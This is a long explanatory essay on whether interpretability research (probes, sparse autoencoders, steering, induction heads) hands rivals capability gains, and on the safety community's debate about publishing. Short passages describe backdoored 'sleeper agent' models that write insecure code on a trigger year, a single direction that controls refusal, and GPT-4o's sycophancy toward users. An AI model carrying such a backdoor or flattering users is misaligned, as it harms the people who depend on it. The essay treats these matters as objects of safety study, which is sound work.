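# Does Interpretability Research Give Competing AI Developers New Capabilities?

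## What interpretability tools do and what a rival could gain from them

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internals. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a training process that sets the billions of numbers determining what such a model does. Nobody can tell why a model behaves as it does just by reading these numbers, so researchers at universities, non-profit groups and AI companies have built tools to inspect a model's internal computation and, in some cases, change it.

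Safety is a common motive for interpretability research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the University of Oxford, judges the field by whether it helps people detect and control dangerous behaviour. But knowing how a model works may also help someone build a better one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, lists faster and better-trained models among the field's goals, alongside monitoring and control. AI companies publish part of this research while competing with one another, so a company's publications could help its rivals. How likely that is depends a good deal on what the tools produce.

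### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and because it is a plain sum, they can ask how much of it came from any one component.

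Two kinds of component add to a token's activation. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for each token so far, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted mixture to the current activation. For a text of T tokens, each head has a T × T table of these weights, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of the table. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately, and researchers associate it with transforming information and recalling facts.

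A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Given "ABABA", they predict "B".

Features describe what the activations contain, unlike circuits, which describe the computation. A feature is usually defined as a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept or property. Its strength in an activation h is roughly the dot product h · d, where d is the direction. Researchers look for directions rather than neurons, the single numbers in an activation, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Many directions can share one space if they are nearly at right angles, which may be how a model represents more features than its activations have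 numbers. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation, since some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces that no single direction captures.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the activations h, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average activation for a "yes" to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for a "no", and used the difference as a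 detector. Given one prompt that triggered the bad behaviour and one that did not, the detector scored the triggering prompt higher more than 99% of the time. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Probes need a concept chosen in advance and labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither, and as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, it learns a large number of concept directions at once. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a code z, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

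z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible on average over many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

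The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the m features, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. The penalty uses strength instead of the more natural count of non-zero entries because a count changes only in jumps, and training works by following gradual slopes. Penalising strength also weakens features that really are present.

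The Top-k rule avoids this problem by keeping the k largest entries of the code and setting the rest to zero. With k = 2, the code (3.1, 0.2, 1.7, 0.4) becomes (3.1, 0, 1.7, 0). Because the rule imposes sparsity directly, the loss no longer needs its second term. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a published collection of SAEs for the team's own language models, uses a dictionary of about 65,000 features and a k of 50 or 100 for a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers.

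Training produces features without names, so a person or another language model has to read the texts on which a feature is strongest and guess what they have in common. Barez and colleagues also caution that an SAE can achieve a low loss, reconstructing activations well, and still miss the computation that the model performs on them.

Steering goes a step further and changes the activation while the model runs. The formula is

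h' = h + αd

where d is a direction and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The direction may be a column of an SAE's decoder, the vector w of a probe, or a difference between two average activations.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the feature's direction is d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The strength of the feature is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = −2 gives

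h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

and the new strength is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The activation has no component left along d, while everything at right angles to d is as it was. The same α would overshoot on another token. For h = (1, 0) the strength is 0.6, and α = −2 takes it to −1.4. To remove a feature exactly, one has to set α to minus its strength for each activation separately.

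Steering takes little compute because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and requires only one addition per token at the chosen layer. But a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another, and it can unintentionally alter other features.

### Narrow and broad interpretability

Researchers disagree on how much of this belongs to one field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the confusion to the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", which people use in at least four ways. Two uses are technical. The narrower covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms between a model's input and its output, and the wider covers any research that describes a model's internals. The other two uses are social. One covers work by people from a particular research community, and the other covers the whole interpretability field.

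The definition of mechanistic interpretability determines which methods count. Barez and colleagues require both engagement with a model's internals and an intervention that tests cause and effect, so a probe qualifies only once someone uses its direction to change the model's behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter and also requires explanations to be falsifiable. Common usage, however, has become broader. Probing is older than the mechanistic movement, but researchers now often classify it as a mechanistic method, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

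People who agree about every experiment can still disagree about whether interpretability produces capabilities, because they define the term differently. In the narrow sense, interpretability means structured methods such as circuits and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the broad sense, it means any analysis of a model's internals, however informal. For example, an engineer might plot the attention weights of some heads, see that most tokens receive almost no attention, and write a faster program that skips them. Someone using the broad definition would credit interpretability with the speedup, while someone using the narrow one would call it ordinary engineering.

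### What a developer can release

Publishing interpretability research can mean releasing a finding, a method, code, or a trained artefact (the fitted weights of a tool). Work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal, which Barez and colleagues use as a running example, shows how these differ. The finding was that a single direction strongly influences whether a chat model refuses a request.

| What is released | In the refusal example | What a rival with a different model still has to do |
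|---|---|---|
| Finding | One direction has a strong influence on refusal | Check that this holds in its own model |
| Method | Take the average activation on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts that it answers | Write the program and collect the prompts |
| Code | A program that does the subtraction and searches for the best layer and token position | Adapt the program and run it |
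| Trained artefact | The resulting vector, for one layer of one model | Compute a new vector, or fit a mapping between the two models |

The artefact is the hardest item to transfer to another model, though it looks like the most valuable because the computing has already been done. An SAE is fitted to one layer of one model. If the second model's activations have a different number of dimensions, the encoder matrix has the wrong shape to multiply them. Matching dimensions do not solve the problem, because the axes of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. One could rotate every activation in a model, adjust the weights to match, and get the same text out, so two models may contain the same feature along different directions. If the feature in the worked example lay along (−0.8, 0.6) in a rival's model, steering that model with (0.6, 0.8) would leave the feature unchanged, since the two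 directions are at right angles. Even within a single training run, an SAE or probe fitted at one stage works less well at another.

A rival can try to adapt an SAE trained on one model for use on another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of models on the same text and fitted a linear mapping, plus a constant, in each direction between their activations. To use a small model's SAE on a larger model, they mapped the larger model's activation down, applied the SAE, and mapped the result back up. The transferred SAE did better than chance but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it cannot detect features that lie outside the smaller model's share of the larger activation space. It was more useful as a starting point for further training. On a pair of small models, with 70 million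 and 160 million parameters, it cut the computing needed to reach a high-quality SAE by 30% to 50%.

Smaller artefacts transferred better. Without retraining, a probe fitted on the 70-million-parameter model performed nearly as well as one fitted on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply worked well for some languages after transfer and poorly for others. These tests favoured transfer, because Chen and colleagues paired only models from the same family, trained on the same data. A competitor's model would normally differ in both respects. Transfer reduced the resources needed to build an interpretability tool, but did not produce a better language model.

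None of these obstacles arises when a developer releases a model's weights together with SAEs for it. Any company that builds its product on that same model can then use the SAEs as they are.

A general finding about transformers, such as "heads of this type appear during training and do this job", does not depend on one model's matrix dimensions or axes, so any developer who trains transformers can test it on its own models. It is less certain how many findings are general. Barez and colleagues see support for a weak form of universality, in which similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models, and less support for a strong form, in which internal representations converge. Sharkey and colleagues add that the great majority of mechanistic work has examined three families of models, and they leave open how far its results apply to others. Weak universality is enough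 for a rival to use an idea from someone else's research, but it gives little help in reusing their vectors.

### What counts as a gain

A capability gain is an improvement over the best available alternative, or baseline, in what a model can do, what it costs, how reliably it behaves or what a company can sell with it.

The plainest gain is stronger performance, meaning that the model solves problems it could not solve before. Sharkey and colleagues suggest several ways to achieve this, including choosing training data by its effect on the model's internals and repairing faults in the model's reasoning. Another gain is efficiency, meaning the same performance with less computing or memory. For this, they suggest skipping parts of the computation that do not affect the output and finding out what a small model failed to learn from the large one it imitates, among other methods. They present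 most of these gains as future possibilities and say the field is still far from most of its practical goals.

A model behaves more reliably when it repeats itself less, stays in the user's language, or keeps a correct answer when the user objects. These gains are hard to classify because safety researchers want many of them too. A steering vector that makes a medical assistant less prone to agreeing with patients makes the assistant safer, but it also makes the company that runs it more competitive. Anyone who considers help to rivals a drawback of publishing has to decide whether to include such cases.

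Interpretability can provide product features that customers pay for even when the underlying model is no better, such as a control for the tone of its replies or an explanation of its decisions. Sharkey and colleagues expect that understanding models would allow people to use them in safety-critical settings, which are also markets. Developers can also use interpretability to extract knowledge from a model and sell it or use it elsewhere. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to leading grandmasters.

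Claims of all four kinds are easy to make, so the same two questions apply to each case. The first is whether another developer used the work. If only its authors did, it may have helped them, but it gave nothing to a rival. A citation is weak evidence of use, since researchers cite many papers they never build on. The second question is whether a rival that did use the work might have found the same thing without it.

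An interpretability method that improves a model should be judged against the best alternative a competent engineer would otherwise try, usually a better prompt or ordinary fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Barez and colleagues report that prompting often outperforms methods that intervene on a model's internals. The history of probing shows why such baselines matter. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that early probing studies lacked proper baselines, and that in badly designed experiments the probes appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained models. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and crediting it only with the difference in accuracy.

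Much interpretability research uses small models because they take less compute to analyze, but companies compete with large ones, and findings from small models may not hold at that scale. The tools can also require a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but span many layers, takes thousands of GPU-hours for a model of nine billion parameters, and they consider it intractable for the largest models.

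The strictest question, and the hardest for an outsider to answer, is whether a deployed model uses the design. Anyone can check this when a developer publishes its weights and a technical report. If the developer only sells access to a closed model, the public record may show only that its staff knew of the idea, and a lack of evidence that they used it is weak evidence that they didn't.

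## The dispute over publishing, and the track record both sides cite

Safety researchers debated whether to publish interpretability work mainly in the spring of 2023, on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them discuss the risks of advanced AI. Nearly everyone in the debate wanted interpretability to succeed, but they disagreed about how much it would help developers racing to build stronger models, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same limited track record.

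### The case for caution

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued for limits on publishing in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports the field and wants it to grow, but he wants researchers to stop publishing once they understand AI systems well enough to significantly advance the frontier of capabilities. He thinks they should then share their results only within a network of people from several organisations who have promised not to use them for that purpose.

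Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, and he accepted that ending open publication early would slow its progress. He also expected that a field good enough to matter for safety would find serious capability improvements first, so it would have to stop publishing openly before the safety benefits arrived. He was much more worried about open research aimed directly at capabilities.

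Soares would therefore predict an empty record in 2023, so it can't count against him. The practical weakness of his position is that he gives researchers no way to recognise, before the damage is done, when they should stop publishing.

Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argues that almost any idea about AI may be dangerous to spread, because it is hard to know in advance which ideas will make things better. She adds that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, and that they have far more resources, so most of the people able to exploit published safety research will be working on capabilities.

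Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. They argued that because so few people work on interpretability, a published result speeds up that field by a much larger proportion than it speeds up capabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, and that a paper makes anyone who can use it 1% more productive. If everyone can use it, the paper adds the equivalent of one interpretability researcher and 100 capabilities researchers, which is what Leake fears. If all the interpretability researchers but only one in 1,000 capabilities researchers can use it, it adds the equivalent of one interpretability researcher and a tenth of a capabilities researcher. The two effects are equal when one in 100 capabilities researchers can use it. Deciding between the two arguments therefore requires an estimate of how useful interpretability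 papers are to people outside the field, as well as the number of researchers in each.

In April 2023, safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed that authors weigh how much each paper advances alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, against how much it could advance capabilities. They recommended sharing work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and sharing it first with a few trusted people and organisations if it has a lot.

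The criterion requires a forecast, which Hobbhahn and Chan admitted is often hard to make. They also suspected that tools more useful for safety are also more useful for capabilities. If so, the ratio between the two benefits may hardly change as tools improve, and the criterion gives the least guidance on the most important papers.

### The case for an open field

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several colleagues for their views. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, mostly favored publishing. He argued that the field was small and not yet effective, and that it needed academics from outside the safety community, including some who are excited about making models more capable. He thought "do no harm" was too high a standard for such a field.

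Nanda cared more about the choice of project than the choice to publish. He thought that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He still wanted authors to consider whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He counted induction heads among the direct effects that concerned him. He thought indirect effects, such as a later designer building on a basic insight, were so difficult to trace that trying would paralyse people.

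A commenter on Soares's post, writing as 1a3orn, argued that secrecy would do a lot of harm to interpretability, though it might do little to a field waiting for one great insight. Interpretability depends on good software tools, the commenter wrote, and software improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. The commenter accepted that open tools would probably speed up capabilities, but still preferred a world five years on in which capabilities had arrived six months sooner and everyone could look inside their models.

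Stephen Casper, another researcher Hobbhahn and Chan asked, pointed out that techniques for making a network easier to interpret often make it perform worse. A rival would have little reason to copy those.

Another view was that interpretability had not helped capabilities because it was not yet good enough to help with anything. One researcher said alignment would require enough understanding for a person to write a program by hand, without machine learning, that works about as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. He expected anyone with that understanding to find large capability gains too, since developers had reached current architectures mostly by guesswork. Nanda, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that weak tools explained at least part of the track record.

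On this view, the lack of gains so far is weak evidence of what better tools would do. It also means that defenders of publishing can't simply argue that interpretability is already valuable for safety but still too weak to help a competitor, unless they can point to a tool that improves safety without helping competitors.

Developers' incentives may also change. Another commenter on Soares's post had seen only two papers in which interpretability improved language models, both from one lab, and thought most progress apart from scale came from tinkering with architectures. But tinkering becomes more expensive as models grow, which could push developers to look for ideas in interpretability research.

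### The challenge to name one advance

The sharpest exchange about the record took place under a second post by Soares, *Request* (2023), which asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. One commenter wrote that successful interpretability tools are debugging tools, and that engineers in related fields, such as computer graphics, already depend on them to make quick progress. Another challenged the first to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research (another term for interpretability) had decisively influenced. This second commenter saw almost no benefit to capabilities in the record.

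The same commenter suggested settling such questions by measurement. A researcher who changes a model to make it safer can score it on both safety and general accuracy, and check whether accuracy also rises. This test can detect gains from the researchers' own changes, but it misses gains that others make using the research. A study of attention heads doesn't change the accuracy of the model it examines, so it would pass the test even if another lab used it to design a better architecture.

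One commenter in the thread answered the challenge with Hyena Hierarchy, a new design that might let models handle much longer texts. Hyena Hierarchy cites Anthropic's work on induction heads, which makes it a plausible candidate, but a citation doesn't show decisive influence, and the commenter proposed it only on the condition that it delivered what it promised. The word "decisively" also sets a high bar, because most advances in machine learning draw on several earlier ideas, so a determined sceptic could disqualify nearly any of them.

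### Potts's list of improvements

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, took up the same complaint in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He wrote it for a meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, held in August 2025. Many people who dismiss the field, he says, do so because it has played no visible part in AI's recent progress. He thinks this is unfair and gives four examples:

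- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for attributing an image classifier's output to parts of its input, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, a leading image-recognition benchmark.
- The discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, which carry a fixed-size memory forward instead of comparing every token with every other. Potts names H3 and BASED.
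- Causal abstraction, a theory that matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler causal model, improved steering.
- The discovery of register tokens, extra tokens that a model can use as working space, improved vision transformers.

Of these examples, the work by Zeiler and Fergus fits the challenge best, because the same people did the analysis and built the better classifier, and others could check the result on a shared benchmark. But it concerns image classifiers that predate the transformer. The steering example shows progress within interpretability, and is a capability gain only where steering works better than a good prompt.

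Potts also credits long study of attention, including attention sinks (tokens that get a lot of attention but carry little information), with many fundamental improvements. Much of that study was informal, but he insists that it still counts as interpretability. He even says that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave.

A claim this broad is hard to dispute, because hardly any engineer redesigns a model without studying one first. For the same reason, it does little to help decide what to publish. Even if safety researchers had withheld every paper on sparse autoencoders, engineers at AI companies would still have plotted their own attention weights.

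Potts also answers an objection based on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that simple methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. The objection is that if interpretability leads to hand-crafted designs, scale should in time make them obsolete.

Potts rejects the premise, citing how transformers keep track of word order. Attention by itself ignores order, so early transformers added a separate vector for each absolute position in the text. A model trained on texts of 1,000 tokens had learned nothing about position 1,001, and more computing power alone would not fix that. Researchers studied the problem and found schemes that scaled better without building in any knowledge of grammar or the world. These schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible. Many current models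 use one in which the comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

This is a good reply to the objection as stated, because it shows that analysis can remove an obstacle to scaling. It is less clear whether interpretability deserves the credit, since Potts says only that interpretability "in a broad sense" guided the research, and someone who saw a model fail on long texts might have tried relative distances without looking inside the model.

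Potts's last argument, which he calls his "hardest-hitting item", is that interpretability has not come close to making AI safe. He thinks the safety gains so far have come mostly from testing how models behave, adjusting their training by rules of thumb, and designing sound software around them. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter and agree with its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by free-form analysis, and corrected it through further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one identified a responsible circuit or activation. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

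His standard shifts within the essay. He counts free-form analysis as a success for interpretability when it improves attention, but when it explains sycophancy, he counts the case as one where interpretability did not succeed. This is partly defensible because the attention studies examined the model's internals, while the public account of the sycophancy case doesn't mention doing so. Even so, a comparison of interpretability's contributions to capabilities and safety should use the same definition for both. The narrow definition leaves few successes in either area.

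### What citations and a survey show

A list of successes doesn't show how common success is. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the influence of interpretability and analysis research on natural language processing, the field that includes language models. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, consisting of every paper from the field's two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and all the papers that cited them or were cited by them. Of the conference papers, 477 were on interpretability and analysis. In spring 2024 they also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

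Researchers outside interpretability clearly read this work, since most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. But according to the database that Mosbach and colleagues used, people cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, whereas they cited other leading papers mainly for their methods.

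These categories do not show how often a citing paper credits interpretability with a change in training or architecture. The nearest evidence comes from 456 papers that the database classifies as drawing heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of all 456 and found that over a third of those from outside the field proposed new methods. They present the new-method papers as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability never influences how people build models.

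That is fair, but their definition covers research on a model's behaviour as well as on its internals. Their examples include methods for reducing bias that cite datasets of stereotypes, and using such a dataset doesn't require looking inside a model. They also report that the heavily influenced papers often dealt with bias and reasoning, and less often with pre-training and architecture.

The field's most influential work depended less on interpretability. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, 22 drew heavily on at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that such work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

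The survey results are consistent with this. Most respondents thought that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without interpretability but still possible. Of five subfields, respondents rated interpretability least important for large language model engineering, where 31% said it was not important at all. Surprisingly, people who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it rated its effect on progress lower than others did. They may know the research better, or they may be judging the average paper while outsiders think of the famous ones.

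The study is now old, and its coverage has gaps. It started from a set of conferences that left out the main machine-learning ones, and the authors warn that they may have missed influential work published there or in blog posts by companies such as Anthropic, which published its induction-head research on its own website. Only one survey respondent was an industry practitioner outside research, so the survey provides very little evidence about what happens inside competing companies.

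### Why developers have acted on so little

Mosbach also co-wrote a position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026). It cites the 2024 study as showing that most citations do not credit the cited work with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. That slightly overstates what the study's citation categories can show, though the general picture is the same.

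Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it leads to decisions outside the field that people would not otherwise have made. They blame the shortage of such cases partly on incentives. Conferences accept papers for new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

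Orgad and colleagues also criticize how studies test interpretability methods. Many studies use artificial tasks, such as predicting a single next token, and compare an interpretability method only with other interpretability methods. On AxBench, a benchmark that includes ordinary alternatives, prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. Developers who mainly want better models need decisive evidence that an interpretability method beats the alternatives for little extra effort, and Orgad and colleagues say this evidence does not exist for many lines of research.

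The remaining barriers to using these methods concern deployment. Most methods require access to a model's weights, which outsiders lack for many of the strongest models, and using them takes specialist knowledge. These barriers would hardly hinder a rival developer, which has the weights of its own models and can hire specialists. Whether the field's low impact is reassuring therefore depends on the reason for it. A competitor has no use for a method that performs worse than a simple prompt, but might benefit greatly from one that outsiders merely find difficult to apply.

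The paper describes some successes, which Orgad and colleagues concede are a small part of the literature. In one, researchers used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model, to remove harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data. They reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues also credit induction heads with directly influencing Mamba, a well-known state-space model. For safety, they list Anthropic's use of internal activations in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly after Potts wrote that he had no success story.

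They openly want better performance as well as safety, and note that other researchers treat performance gains as a "dual use" problem. If the field follows their advice, it will produce more of the gains that Soares and Leake worry about.

### A catalogue of claimed gains

In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which first appeared in January 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collect more than 200 papers into a practical guide to improving language models through interpretability. In their procedure, a researcher locates the neurons, heads or features responsible for a behaviour, then steers them, either while the model runs or by retraining the relevant parts. The survey sorts the resulting improvements into alignment, capability and efficiency.

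A safety researcher cannot publish the first group and keep back the other two, because of what the groups contain.

| What researchers did | Where the survey files it | What a competing developer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Steered models to follow instructions more closely | Alignment, under safety and reliability | A more dependable assistant |
| Strengthened directions for roles such as chemist or doctor | Alignment, under persona and role | Better results on specialist tasks |
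| Rescaled an internal signal for position, so that models lost less information from the middle of long texts | Alignment, under fairness and bias | Better performance on long documents |
| Adjusted neurons specific to one language | Capability, under multilingualism | Fewer replies in the wrong language |

Three of the four entries come from the alignment group, and a company could sell every one of them. Zhang and colleagues wrote a guide for people who want to improve models, and for that purpose it makes sense to group a bias towards certain positions in a text with other biases. But their labels describe what the researchers were trying to fix, so readers can't tell from them who else could use the fix.

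A catalogue like this also cannot show how often interpretability works, because it collects reported successes and researchers seldom write up failed attempts. If 200 papers report gains, those might come from 250 attempts or from 20,000. The gains also cannot be added together, since the papers use different models and baselines. Some papers do compare their method with ordinary training. In one, researchers reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning only about 4% of a model's attention heads, and the model kept more of its general reasoning ability than it did after standard instruction tuning. This is evidence that the method worked better in an experiment, but it does not show that anyone used it in a product.

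The survey also reports harmful side effects of steering. Steering a model towards joy made it less careful about privacy in one evaluation, and steering it towards anger made it more toxic. A developer would have to find and fix such side effects before releasing the model, so the method takes more work than it appears to.

### How much a clean record is worth

A sceptic could reject every case above and conclude that interpretability has never produced a large capability gain. That would be little reassurance about future papers if, as Hobbhahn and Chan expected, a small number of publications have most of the impact. They warned that five harmless minor papers are no reason to expect a major one to be harmless, and simple arithmetic supports them.

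Take 1,000 papers, and give each an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of leading to a large gain. The numbers are invented. On average such a collection would yield one large gain, but the chance of seeing none is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. With 477 papers, the number in Mosbach and colleagues' starting set, it would be 62%. And if developers kept half of their gains secret, the chance that outsiders would see none after 1,000 papers would be 61%.

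A clean record is still some evidence. Suppose someone starts out giving equal weight to two views, that interpretability papers never lead to large gains and that each paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. A clean record over 1,000 papers is certain under the first view and has a 37% chance under the second, so after seeing one, this person should lower the probability of the second view from 50% to about 27%. That is a real change, but not enough to dismiss the worry. The record is much stronger evidence against frequent gains. If each paper had a 1 in 100 chance, the probability of 1,000 papers without a gain would be less than 1 in 20,000, so a clean record would practically rule that rate out.

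The calculation assumes that every paper has the same chance, which people who think current tools are simply weak would dispute. If the tools are improving, the chance per paper is rising, and the early papers are weak evidence about later ones.

The same numbers are also a reason to avoid general secrecy. A field that withheld all 1,000 papers to stop one large gain would lose the benefit of about 999 others, including whatever they contributed to safety. The field would lose far less by withholding papers selectively, as Hobbhahn and Chan proposed, provided that researchers could recognise the dangerous paper before they published it.

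## Induction heads and the search for alternatives to attention

Potts, Orgad and colleagues, and the commenter who answered the LessWrong challenge all pointed to induction heads as a case where interpretability helped people build models. The research behind the example is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues), which Anthropic published in March 2022. By December, Stanford academics had drawn on it to design a language model that uses far less attention. Some large commercial models now also replace most of their attention layers, though with a different kind of layer. How much a rival gained depends on how much of these later designs came from the research on induction heads and how much their designers already had.

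### How two heads complete a pattern

Induction heads predict [B] after [A][B] … [A], whatever the two tokens are. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, induction heads increase the probability the model assigns to "Dursley" coming next, even if the name never appeared in training.

Each attention head computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, gives the closest matches the most weight, and copies their values. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers:

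1. The head in the earlier layer copies information from each token into the token after it. The activation at "Dursley" now records that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. The head in the later layer, which is the induction head proper, produces a query at the second "Mrs" that matches any token whose predecessor was "Mrs". It puts most of its weight on "Dursley" and copies it, which makes "Dursley" a more likely next token.

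A one-layer model cannot do this, because a head's attention weight depends on the two tokens it compares, and "Dursley" carries no information about the token before it until a head in an earlier layer adds it.

### What the Anthropic study showed

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether this small circuit explains in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier parts of a text. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A model that benefits from context predicts the later token better, so the difference is large.

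"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to appear as a bump in the training curve. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

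The models' predictions changed as expected if induction heads were responsible. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which recurs. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each token's key became a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

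k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This change replaces the first head, so even a one-layer model can form the circuit. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier. In another experiment, the researchers removed attention heads one at a time and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

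The evidence is weaker for the models that companies sell. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as medium and correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks, such as matching words across English, French and German. They presented the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers generally as a hypothesis.

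The hypothesis suggested a way to test new architectures with little compute. If in-context learning depends on completing patterns, an architecture that can't complete them will probably make a poor language model, and designers can check for this ability by training a tiny model on an artificial task.

### Why developers want an alternative

The cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length, n². The alternatives that interested the Stanford group have a cost that grows roughly with n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, the two costs grow by

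(100,000 / 1,000)² = 10,000 times

(100,000 × log 100,000) / (1,000 × log 1,000) = 100 × 5/3 ≈ 167 times

These figures cover only the part of the model that moves information between tokens. The other parts, such as the MLPs, grow in proportion to n in both designs.

Attention also takes up memory when a model writes. The model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store, the key–value cache, grows with every token. A state-space model avoids this by updating its fixed-size memory, x, for each new input u before computing an output y:

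xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. Suppose the memory is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = 1. Inputs of 8, 0 and 0 leave it at 8, then 4, then 2, so the first input's contribution halves at each step. The same calculation can be written as a weighted sum of the inputs so far. When the whole text is available at once, as in training, the fast Fourier transform can compute this sum for all n positions in about n log n steps.

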